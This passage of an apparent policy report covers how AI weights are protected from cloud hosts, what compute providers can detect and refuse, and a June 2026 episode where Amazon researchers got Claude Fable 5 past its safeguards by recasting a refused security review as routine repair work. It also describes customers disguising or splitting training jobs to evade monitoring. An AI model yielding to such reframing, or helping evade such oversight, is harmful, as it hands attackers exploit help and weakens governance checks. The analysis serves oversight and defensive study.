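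AWS has also made exceptions to its promise about prompts. According to the European edition of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review messages that automated filters flag. Some customers are exempt until the end of 2026. The exceptions cover only prompts and answers, so they don't weaken the protection of weights, but they show that "zero operator access" is a policy AWS can change for a particular model.

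A developer that rents bare infrastructure from AWS can do more of the checking itself. In Kazuya's transcript, the engineers describe a feature that AWS launched in 2025 to measure everything a virtual machine loads at startup. The developer can write a rule that releases the key only to a machine with the right measurements. If the developer builds the machine's software with no way to log in, neither its own staff nor Amazon's can get in. The feature works with accelerators, unlike AWS's older Nitro Enclaves, which have no access to GPUs.

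Microsoft's counterpart is Azure Confidential VMs, and Google's is Confidential VMs with a service called Confidential Space. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that these provide some of the guarantees their design needs. Nvidia supplies the hardware protection for its own GPUs, and all three clouds can build on that protection.

The choice of chip limits how a developer can protect its weights from the provider. Jang reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and Anthropic trains and runs Claude partly on TPUs. When an accelerator has no protection of its own, a host can attach it to an enclave on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is not fully secure, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

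### Physical access

Confidential computing protects weights better against a host's software than against someone who can open the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reviews two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which researchers attached a device to a machine's memory and extracted secrets from enclaves. Both attacks exploit the fact that current processors always encrypt the same data in the same place to the same result, which leaves patterns in the data visible. Chip makers would have to change the processor's encryption hardware to fix this, so machines already in data centres will stay vulnerable.

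*TEE Anchor* points out that these attacks require physical access to the machine, so a guarded data centre offers good resistance. The guards help protect a developer's weights from outsiders, but not from the host, because they work for the host.

The AMD guide assumes that the software layer controlled by the host may be hostile, but that whoever has the machine will not physically attack the chips. It acknowledges that the host and the holder of the machine are usually the same company. On this view, the 2025 attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model, the list of attacks a design is meant to stop. This reasonably describes what AMD sells, but a developer still has to deal with the excluded attacks, some of which AMD has begun to address.

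Nvidia's protection has a similar limit. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's GPUs, places sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, including opening the chip to probe its internal connections. RAND's framework requires enclaves at SL4 and above to withstand physical attacks, so confidential computing as AMD and Nvidia offer it today doesn't meet SL4 on its own.

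### Did Anthropic promise to keep its hosts out?

In November 2025, the risk from hosts became the subject of a public argument about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards the company would apply as its models became more capable. Under the ASL-3 standard in the policy then in force, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal weights, including corporate espionage teams. This aim did not cover "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who had access to systems that process weights or could request it.

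Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic had promised to protect Claude's weights from corporate espionage teams, that this promise should cover the companies hosting Claude, and that Anthropic's practice fell short of it. As far as he could tell, the weights were in ordinary Amazon and Google data centres, and Microsoft had just begun hosting them too. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and he thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much trouble. Habryka didn't consider it especially reckless to host Claude this way, but he thought it was inconsistent with what Anthropic had promised.

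Two people from Anthropic replied in the comments. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky said that an update in May had put Habryka's scenario outside the policy by excluding sophisticated insiders. He understood "insiders" to include people at other companies with authorised access. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. Given how capable the models were at the time, he was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists.

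Habryka answered that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that they had in mind 50 to 100 people, while Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky disputed this, saying that most of the people his definition covered worked at Anthropic. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. Max Hodak argued on Twitter that the chance was close to zero, since the theft would be a crime and would permanently damage Microsoft. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain.

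Habryka has the better argument about the wording. The policy's list of attackers mentions "internal employees" separately from corporate espionage teams, and a reader would not guess that the host's executives count as insiders. Karnofsky accepted that the next version should be clearer. He is probably right that theft by a host was unlikely, given how much a cloud company would lose if anyone found out. But neither reply explained what would physically stop a host that tried, so people outside Anthropic can't tell how much the weights' safety depends on technical barriers rather than on the hosts' good behaviour.

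### A data centre with fewer ways in

An ordinary cloud has to run many kinds of software for many customers, and every feature gives attackers something else to try. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, argues that reaching SL5 requires radically simpler systems. In 2025 she still considered it an open question whether a developer could run models for users at SL5.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for a building that only runs finished models and protects them against the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, so that breaking into one doesn't automatically give an attacker access to the others. The parts are connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. An attacker who gained control of an inbound link could not use it to bring weights out. Engineers would use mathematical proofs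 to check the rules for exchanging data between the parts. Each component would have only the features it needs, down to its circuits.

Earlier planning work suggests that such a building would offer only intermittent service and that its users would have to tolerate delays. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) plan an AI data centre that has to withstand attacks by a state. They chose custom equipment, fixed software and no networking, with strict limits on what anyone can bring into the building and as few people on site as possible. They also considered the usual alternative, a general-purpose system with extra security controls, and concluded that it has limited upside.

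Some of these choices also reduce the risk from the host. With few people in the building and strict equipment checks, there are fewer opportunities to attach a device to a machine. The developer would still have to trust the people who build the site and control entry to it, but that group would be much smaller than an ordinary cloud provider's staff.

RAND says that operators could build such centres today with proven technology. This is more optimistic than its 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible, but the new design covers only a narrow part of what a developer does with its weights. It is also still a proposal, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next steps.

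RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their limits make them unsuitable for general use. Fixed software would make it difficult for developers to replace their commercial models, which they do often. AWS offers web search and long-running background tasks with some Bedrock models, and a centre with so few connections would probably have to drop web search and perhaps the background tasks. A government analyst working on secret documents might accept that, but most of Bedrock's customers would not, so the weights behind commercial services will probably stay in general-purpose clouds.

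## What a provider can refuse, and what it must know to do so

A compute provider can decline to run a developer's model, or stop running it. Refusal here means the provider's own decision to deny, limit, attach conditions to or withdraw hosting for a model, a customer or a use.

### Forms of refusal

Before training, a provider can deny the developer the computing capacity it needs, which may prevent the model from ever existing. Once a model is finished, the provider can decline to list it in its catalogue, or list it on conditions, for example that only vetted customers may use it or that the developer first hands over its safety tests. If a job is already running, the provider can slow or suspend it while it investigates. It can also withdraw a model that customers already use, or keep the model available but cut off one customer or forbid one use, such as writing attack software.

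| Form of refusal | What the provider must know | On bare infrastructure | On a managed model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny capacity for a training run | Who the customer is, how much computing power it wants, what it plans to train | Can turn the customer away, but depends on the customer for facts about the model | Seldom arises, since the catalogue offers finished models |
| Decline to list a model | What the model can do and how well its safeguards hold | Doesn't arise, since there is no catalogue | Can do so before any customer has access |
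| List a model on conditions | The same, and whether everyone keeps to the conditions | Can write conditions into the contract, but has trouble checking them | Can enforce many conditions itself, because it runs the model |
| Slow or suspend a job | Which machines the job uses and why it is a concern | Can do so, but has to infer what it is stopping | Can do so for a model or a customer |
| Withdraw a model | Where the model is running | Can't single out a model, only close the account | Can remove it for everyone |
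| Cut off a customer or one use | Who the customer is and, for a single use, what it is doing | Can cut off the customer; needs outside information about the use | Can cut off the customer, and can stop a use if it has access to the prompts |

A provider refuses a customer only when the decision is its own. If a court orders AWS to close an account, AWS is carrying out the court's decision. Much of what Heim and colleagues call enforcement likewise means carrying out someone else's decision. Under the rules they imagine, a provider would withhold computing power for a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. They add that providers could write AI safety rules into their own terms of service. Enforcing those rules would be refusal, because the provider would have chosen them.

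Filtering a single prompt is a much smaller step because it blocks only one answer, and the customer can immediately ask something else. But a provider with a broad filter, such as one that blocks every question about viruses, has in effect forbidden a use. Reporting a concern to a government does not affect hosting, so a provider may report a model and continue to sell it.

### What the provider can see

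A provider of bare infrastructure learns a lot about its customers without opening their files. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. Providers collect names, payment details and internet addresses. They know how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, and they measure power use and the traffic between machines. Some also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Customers can fake much of the identity information but hardly the number of chips they pay for.

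Providers don't normally see a customer's code, data or weights, so Heim and colleagues separate two kinds of enforcement. Account-level enforcement means revoking a customer's access, which providers do routinely. Model-level enforcement means revoking access because the machines are running a particular model, or because a model is behaving dangerously. In 2024 they judged model-level enforcement impossible unless the provider looked directly at the customer's code or data.

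That impossibility was partly contractual. A provider that manages the hypervisor on an ordinary machine could probably read its memory, but the provider promises in its terms of service not to do so without permission, unless it needs to in order to keep the machines working or comply with the law. On a "bare metal" machine, the customer is responsible for all the software, though the provider still controls the network.

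A managed model service removes most of this obstacle. AWS itself runs the models on Bedrock, so it can take one down without affecting the others. It knows which model it is running but may not know how dangerous that model is, for example, whether it can find flaws in a bank's software. AWS can test the model by sending it prompts, as any customer can, but good tests of dangerous abilities take specialists and time. Without such tests, it must rely on what the developer, a government institute or outside researchers have found.

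Knowing what customers do with a model is harder than knowing which model they use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that checks on training involve a few large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs. Checks on inference must handle enormous numbers of small requests, many from other programs. A thousand requests for help with code may come from a software company or a criminal, and each may look harmless by itself.

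### Counting operations

Some refusals depend on the size of a job, particularly refusals to supply a training run. Compute accounting means estimating how many operations, or single calculations, a customer's machines have carried out. The simplest method multiplies four numbers:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak in use × seconds

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, and the customer's software averages 40% of that peak. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the total is 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000, or about 4.1 × 10^25 operations.

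The provider can get the number of chips and the time from its billing records, and the peak speed from the chip's specifications. The share of peak speed in use is less certain, and without it the provider can only calculate a ceiling by assuming that the chips ran at full speed. In this example the ceiling is about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. According to Ansari, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while a since-revoked US order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. The customer is over the European threshold on either estimate, but whether it is over the American one depends on how close the chips came to full speed.

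A provider can narrow the range by measuring. Heim and colleagues list counters on the chip that record instructions, data moving in and out of the chip's memory, traffic between machines, and power use. Power use is the roughest measure because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

Estimates from billing data alone can differ widely. Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach 10^26 operations. Multiplying the same figures by a peak of 10^15 operations a second for each chip gives 1.6 × 10^26. The difference matters little for finding the few customers with enough machines to train a leading model, but it matters when a customer is close to a legal threshold.

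The total also covers everything the customer did. An account that used 4.1 × 10^25 operations may have trained one large model or ten smaller ones, or trained nothing and served millions of users. And a low total doesn't show that a model is harmless. Ansari notes that a developer can get more out of a model by letting it work longer on each question or try many times. In his example, an ability that would take 10^26 operations of training if the model answered at once would take perhaps only 10^24 if the model could do more work when used.

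### Recognising what kind of job is running

A provider can use workload classification to find out what the operations were for without reading the customer's code. This method infers the kind of job from technical traces. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes how training and inference differ in power use. Training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days to months, while demand from inference is less predictable because it depends on how many people are using the model. Heim and colleagues add that large training jobs have regular patterns of traffic between machines and exchange little data with the internet.

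In one cited study, classifiers were 95% accurate at telling apart AI jobs with ten different model designs. This is promising, but a provider's task is harder. Researchers mostly ran the jobs in such studies themselves, with standardised software and data, on a few kinds of machine. A commercial cloud is far more varied, and the provider wants to find a few important jobs among all the others.

Because the jobs that matter are rare, even an accurate classifier is hard to act on. Suppose a provider runs 2,000 jobs, of which 20 matter, and the classifier mislabels 5% of each group. It flags 19 of the 20 jobs that matter and 99 of the other 1,980, so only 19 of its 118 flags are right, or about one in six.

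Acting on mistaken flags would be expensive. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, suspending a 20,000-chip job for a day wastes $960,000 of computing time. A provider that did this to innocent customers several times a month would soon lose customers.

Classifiers have improved since 2024. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to the code, data or weights. It missed about 1% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of everything else.

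Even with those error rates, only about 20 of the 80 flags in the example above would be right. That figure assumes that the 20 important jobs are the only training jobs on the cloud, but many customers train small, harmless models, and a classifier that detected training perfectly would flag all of those too.

Size is a better filter. Suppose only 40 of the 2,000 jobs use enough chips to train a leading model, and all 20 that matter are among them. The original classifier, with its 5% error rate, would then flag 19 jobs correctly and one falsely. Heim and colleagues recommend a procedure along these lines. The provider works out which of its machines could train a leading model. It checks the identity of anyone who wants to use them, asks what the job is for, and uses the classifier to test the answer. If the classifier contradicts the customer, staff investigate before anyone stops the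 job.

Customers may also try to disguise what they are doing. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated classification as ready for use only with cooperative customers, because nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate disguise. Rahman and Tajdari reported such tests two months later. Their classifier was right 95.2% of the time on average against kinds of disguise that were new to it, but it did worse against customers who knew how it worked. Their largest machines had eight chips, so the result still needs to be confirmed on clusters of thousands.

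One reason to expect training to remain recognisable is that it requires calculations that inference doesn't, and a customer can't skip them. To train a model, the chip first runs the data forward through it, as in inference, and then works backward to calculate how each weight should change. The backward step takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, so training takes about three times as much calculation as inference for the same amount of text.

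The method doesn't reveal which model the customer is training or running, and it is weakest for the jobs where the particular model matters most. Rahman and Tajdari describe another system, WAVE, that sorts inference jobs into families of models with 87% to 93% accuracy. It adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours, which is too slow for any provider to use routinely. The 2024 conclusion about model-level enforcement therefore still largely holds on bare infrastructure, unless the customer cooperates.

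### Sealing and inspecting

Confidential computing stops a provider from reading the model weights on its machines, but it also makes refusal harder. On an ordinary machine, a provider that has promised not to look at a customer's work still can if it has a good reason. With confidential computing, it can't read prompts or answers, so it can't see whether the customer is planning a cyberattack. If the customer's own model is protected in the same way, the provider can't see which model it is.

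Even when a machine is sealed, the provider still knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, and can measure how much power the chips draw. It can count operations, probably recognise a large training run, and close the account. But it can't check the memory for a stolen model, as it could on an ordinary machine if the law allowed it. If a security agency warns that a tenant is running one, the provider has to either shut the tenant down without verifying the warning or leave the model running.

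The conflict is milder on a managed model service, where the provider loads the model and so knows what is in the enclave. The provider mainly loses the ability to see how customers use the model. AWS has partly regained that ability for the Claude models whose traffic it retains.

Inspection from outside also carries a risk for the developer. Rahman and Tajdari cite researchers who worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a graphics chip's power cable. A provider that measures its tenants' machines in great detail to classify their jobs might also learn some of their technical secrets. The coarse readings that Rahman and Tajdari use reveal much less, which is a good reason to prefer them.

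The proposed solution is for the customer to prove a few chosen facts through attestation and keep everything else confidential. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer could use this method to prove that it had run a particular safety test, that the model got a particular result, or that a certain dataset was not used in training.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) sets out how this could work for a safety test. The developer puts its encrypted model into an enclave and the auditor puts in the encrypted test, without either seeing the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result. When someone later uses the model in an enclave, another record can show that the answer came from the tested model. A host could require these records before running a sealed model, which would be a form of conditional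 hosting.

A drawback of the design is that the test runs on a compressed copy of the model. A developer that deploys the full version has to persuade others that the copy behaves much the same, which could be untrue for a dangerous ability that only just appears in the full model. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes a broader scheme that works across ordinary processors and graphics chips and can also cover facts about training and datasets, but it too is a research system.

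Commercial services have begun to offer part of this. Microsoft's Azure has a confidential inference service that publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). Anyone can check the policy, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes. This lets Microsoft prove to its customers what it is running, but a provider that wants grounds for refusal needs the tenant to prove to the host what the tenant is running. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that companies had yet to fully validate such proofs or use them in production. Ansari also lists subverting attestation and lying about which model is running as threats from companies that deploy models, as the tenant does here.

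Fingerprints are also better suited to approving models than to banning them. Even a trivial change to the weights produces a new fingerprint, so a list of banned models would miss every altered copy. A list of approved models would work, but the provider would have to approve each version a customer adapts for its business. Providers of general-purpose machines would probably consider doing this only for their largest customers.

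### Hard cases

#### An altered open-weight model on rented machines

Suppose a customer downloads an open-weight model, retrains it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and runs it on a rented machine. The developer isn't involved and may never hear of it. A model with 70 billion parameters, each taking up one byte, needs 70 gigabytes of memory for its weights, which fit on a single Nvidia H200 chip with 141 gigabytes. That is a tiny job by a cloud provider's standards, so compute accounting won't pick it out, and a classifier will correctly label it as ordinary inference.

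A provider may decline to list a model in its own catalogue but still rent out the machine on which the model runs. A provider that says it refuses to host a model should therefore say whether the refusal covers only its catalogue or also the machines it rents out.

In practice, the provider can refuse the customer once someone else, such as a victim, a researcher or the police, tells it what is going on. Ansari concludes that retraining can remove protections inside a model, but that controls the platform applies from outside can survive. But on bare infrastructure, the provider usually has no such controls over prompts, because the customer runs the software.

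#### A job split across several clouds

If a customer divides a training run of 10^26 operations equally among five providers, each provider sees only 2 × 10^25 operations, and one that refuses withholds only a fifth of the computation. Splitting the work isn't evidence of bad intent, since Anthropic openly spreads its work over several companies' machines.

Researchers disagree about how easily providers could detect jobs that customers split up to avoid the rules. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could do so under realistic assumptions about what clouds can observe. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that detection will be difficult unless providers share information, because newer training methods need less communication between machines, which makes it more practical to spread a job over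 several sites. Rahman and Tajdari point out that Seferis and Fist's argument depends on each host being able to classify its own jobs. Their results make that assumption more believable, but they don't give providers a way to share information.

Heim and colleagues recommend that each provider record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total computation so far, because a high rate can reveal a large job split among providers before any one share crosses a threshold. They also argued in 2024 that if the threshold were set slightly above the largest existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it, and that few providers had enough machines. This argument gets weaker as models grow and more companies build large data centres, unless governments keep raising the threshold.

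Money may be easier to trace than computation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that a group secretly assembling its own hardware would have to spend about $441 million to produce a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B under the limits of a proposed treaty. Purchases of that size leave records that investigators can follow. A compute provider sees only its own invoices, so governments would have to do the tracing. Sharing customer data among providers would help, but Heim and colleagues warn that it could raise antitrust problems because the providers compete with each other.

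#### A hyperscaler that hosts its own model

When Google runs Gemini in its own data centres, it has all the information a provider could want, including the weights, test results and prompts. But if Google decides not to release a version of Gemini, it is acting as the developer, so calling this refusal by a compute provider would suggest an outside check that doesn't exist. The arrangement would come closer to an outside check if Google's cloud division had the authority to turn down a model from its AI laboratory, and if people outside Google could confirm that it sometimes did.

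A provider is in a more awkward position when it declines a competitor's model while selling one of its own with similar abilities. The refusal may be justified, but the provider should at least be able to show that it applied the same tests to both. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply whether a company rents out its machines or uses them itself. They warn that a company that is both provider and developer has unusually strong reasons to report falsely, and they suggest inspections, whistleblower protections and rules to keep the two roles independent.

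Outside inspectors can't rely on the readings such a company provides from its machines, because it controls the software that reports them. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note that current graphics chips supply little data that an outsider can trust, and they look for measurements that would work even if the machine's owner were dishonest. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used the power draw of a single H200 chip to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models their classifier had not seen before.

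*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the electricity load of a whole building, measured at one meter, when a large training run is added to many smaller jobs. It compares this with the load when inference replaces the large run, which lowers the average power draw. If the difference can be detected reliably at a real meter, a regulator might learn that Google was training a large model after saying it wasn't. The regulator would still need access to the model, or to people who had tested it, to learn whether it was dangerous.

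## Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Amazon was hosting. Amazon reportedly told the US government, and about a day later the model was offline worldwide.

### A restricted model and its public version

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic had held its earlier Mythos model back from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April it gave that model to a small group of organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. Amazon and Microsoft were among the 12 launch partners, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

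Only a small number of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check its prompts and answers. If a request looks dangerous, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

AWS offered Fable 5 from the first day, both on Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). It was one of the models that Bedrock customers could use only if they shared their data with Anthropic, a condition set by Anthropic rather than AWS. AWS explained at launch that retaining the data for 30 days would let Anthropic detect patterns of misuse that don't show up in a single exchange.

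### From Amazon's tests to the shutdown

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of its release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they found a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards, and it then identified several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other developers' models.

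It is less clear whose idea the conversation was. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to a government request for feedback. Both accounts could be true if the "request" was the officials' suggestion that Jassy call Bessent. But if the government had asked Amazon to test Fable 5, Amazon volunteered much less than most headlines suggested.

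Amazon may not have been the only company to warn officials. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it doesn't name them or say what they had found.

On Friday morning, Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met to discuss the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency, and that officials felt they had "proof". At about 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source cited by Axios, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in a series of calls that a narrow bypass was much less serious than one that removed the safeguards altogether,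 but he did not persuade the officials.

The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an export control that barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

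### What is on the record

Anthropic has confirmed that Amazon's researchers found the bypass and that the government learned of their report. Almost all the information about how the report reached the government comes from anonymous sources.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic, by name |
| The government restricted both models on 12 June | Anthropic, by name; Bloomberg News also obtained a copy of the directive |
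| Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | White House adviser David Sacks, by name |
| Jassy raised the finding with officials | Unnamed sources in several outlets |
| Amazon was answering a government request | One unnamed source, in Cai and Haslett |
| At least five other companies called officials | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down | Unnamed sources close to Anthropic |

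Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied the calls. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask a leading cloud provider for advice on security risks, and that the company doesn't discuss the details. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sacks attributed the finding to a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. Several outlets, including Reuters (carried by The Standard), have independently reported Jassy's role, so it is probably true. The claim about the five other companies is weaker because Axios is its only original source.

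### The dispute over the evidence

Sacks gave the government's side in a social media post the day after the shutdown, writing that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and had "reluctantly" imposed the control when he refused. Unnamed officials were harsher, with one blaming Anthropic's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

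Anthropic replied that the bypass had released nothing dangerous. In its tests, several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model it tested (at least eight, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models) could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, any gap in Fable 5's safeguards is alarming because the model is so capable. Anthropic instead compared what the safeguards had let through with what an attacker could already get elsewhere.

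Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She used to work at Microsoft and serves on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review. It complied when the researchers presented the job as routine repair work, and they manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

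Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and says it isn't a bypass. She is probably right that the work was ordinary, but Fable 5 refused a task when the researchers described it one way and did much of it when they described it another way. That bypasses the safeguard as Anthropic built it, and Anthropic calls it a bypass. Her "scripts that test the patches" may also be what Anthropic calls exploit code, since one way to test a patch is to see whether the attack still works.

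Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers worked with known and planted flaws, which is suitable for testing whether the safeguards work but shows little about what the model could do with harder material. An attacker would care whether the technique let Fable 5 find flaws that no other model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but others can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published enough about its tests and Amazon's report isn't public.

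Public evidence favors Anthropic's position on the finding itself. Nobody has described, on the record, an output from the bypass that would have given an attacker something new. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But this is Anthropic's account, and the National Security Agency, which may have seen more, has not explained its view.

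Other reporting suggests the bypass was only part of the reason for the directive. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, reprinted from The Washington Post, says officials had been considering export controls for weeks. They had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had also given it to about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. They saw the problem Amazon reported as the latest in a series of lapses. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used the model. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it.

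If that reporting is correct, the same warning about a developer the government trusted might have led to a quiet request for a fix.

### The fix and the return of the models

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure applies only to that specific technique, and a reworded version might get through more often. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also analyses usage for patterns of misuse, so a hundred attempts might well attract attention.

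The fix made the model less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that users complained about this within days. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. The classifier seems to have stopped the technique, but it also weakened the model roughly as she had predicted.

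The government allowed the models back in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a first set of users, made up of over 100 US companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (Classmethod, 2026) describes using it on AWS that same day.

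### Scoring the jailbreak

Security researchers rate software flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. They had no such scale for jailbreaks, so Amodei and the officials had no agreed way to settle whether this one was serious. When the controls ended, Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four criteria:

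- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

A fuller version, which Anthropic still calls an early draft, followed within days, and *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on it on 4 July. The scores on the four criteria add up to a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, for example because nobody can fix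 the problem soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

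Applied to what is publicly known about Amazon's finding, the criteria give roughly this result:

| Criterion | Relevant facts | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Less capable models found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit | Zero |
| Breadth | It worked on several flaws, but Anthropic says it unlocked only one kind of low-risk task | Low |
| Ease of weaponization | The prompting was simple, but people had to do several further steps by hand | Middling |
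| Discoverability | The report was private, but the technique was easy to hit upon and soon public | High |

The zero in the first row makes the finding CJS-0, whatever the other rows contain. If the government was right that the bypass gave attackers something new, the other three criteria would also count, and the ease of finding the technique would raise the total. The framework therefore narrows the dispute to whether the technique lets Fable 5 find or exploit flaws that other available models can't. To test this, people would need to try the technique on harder flaws than the ones Amazon is known to have used.

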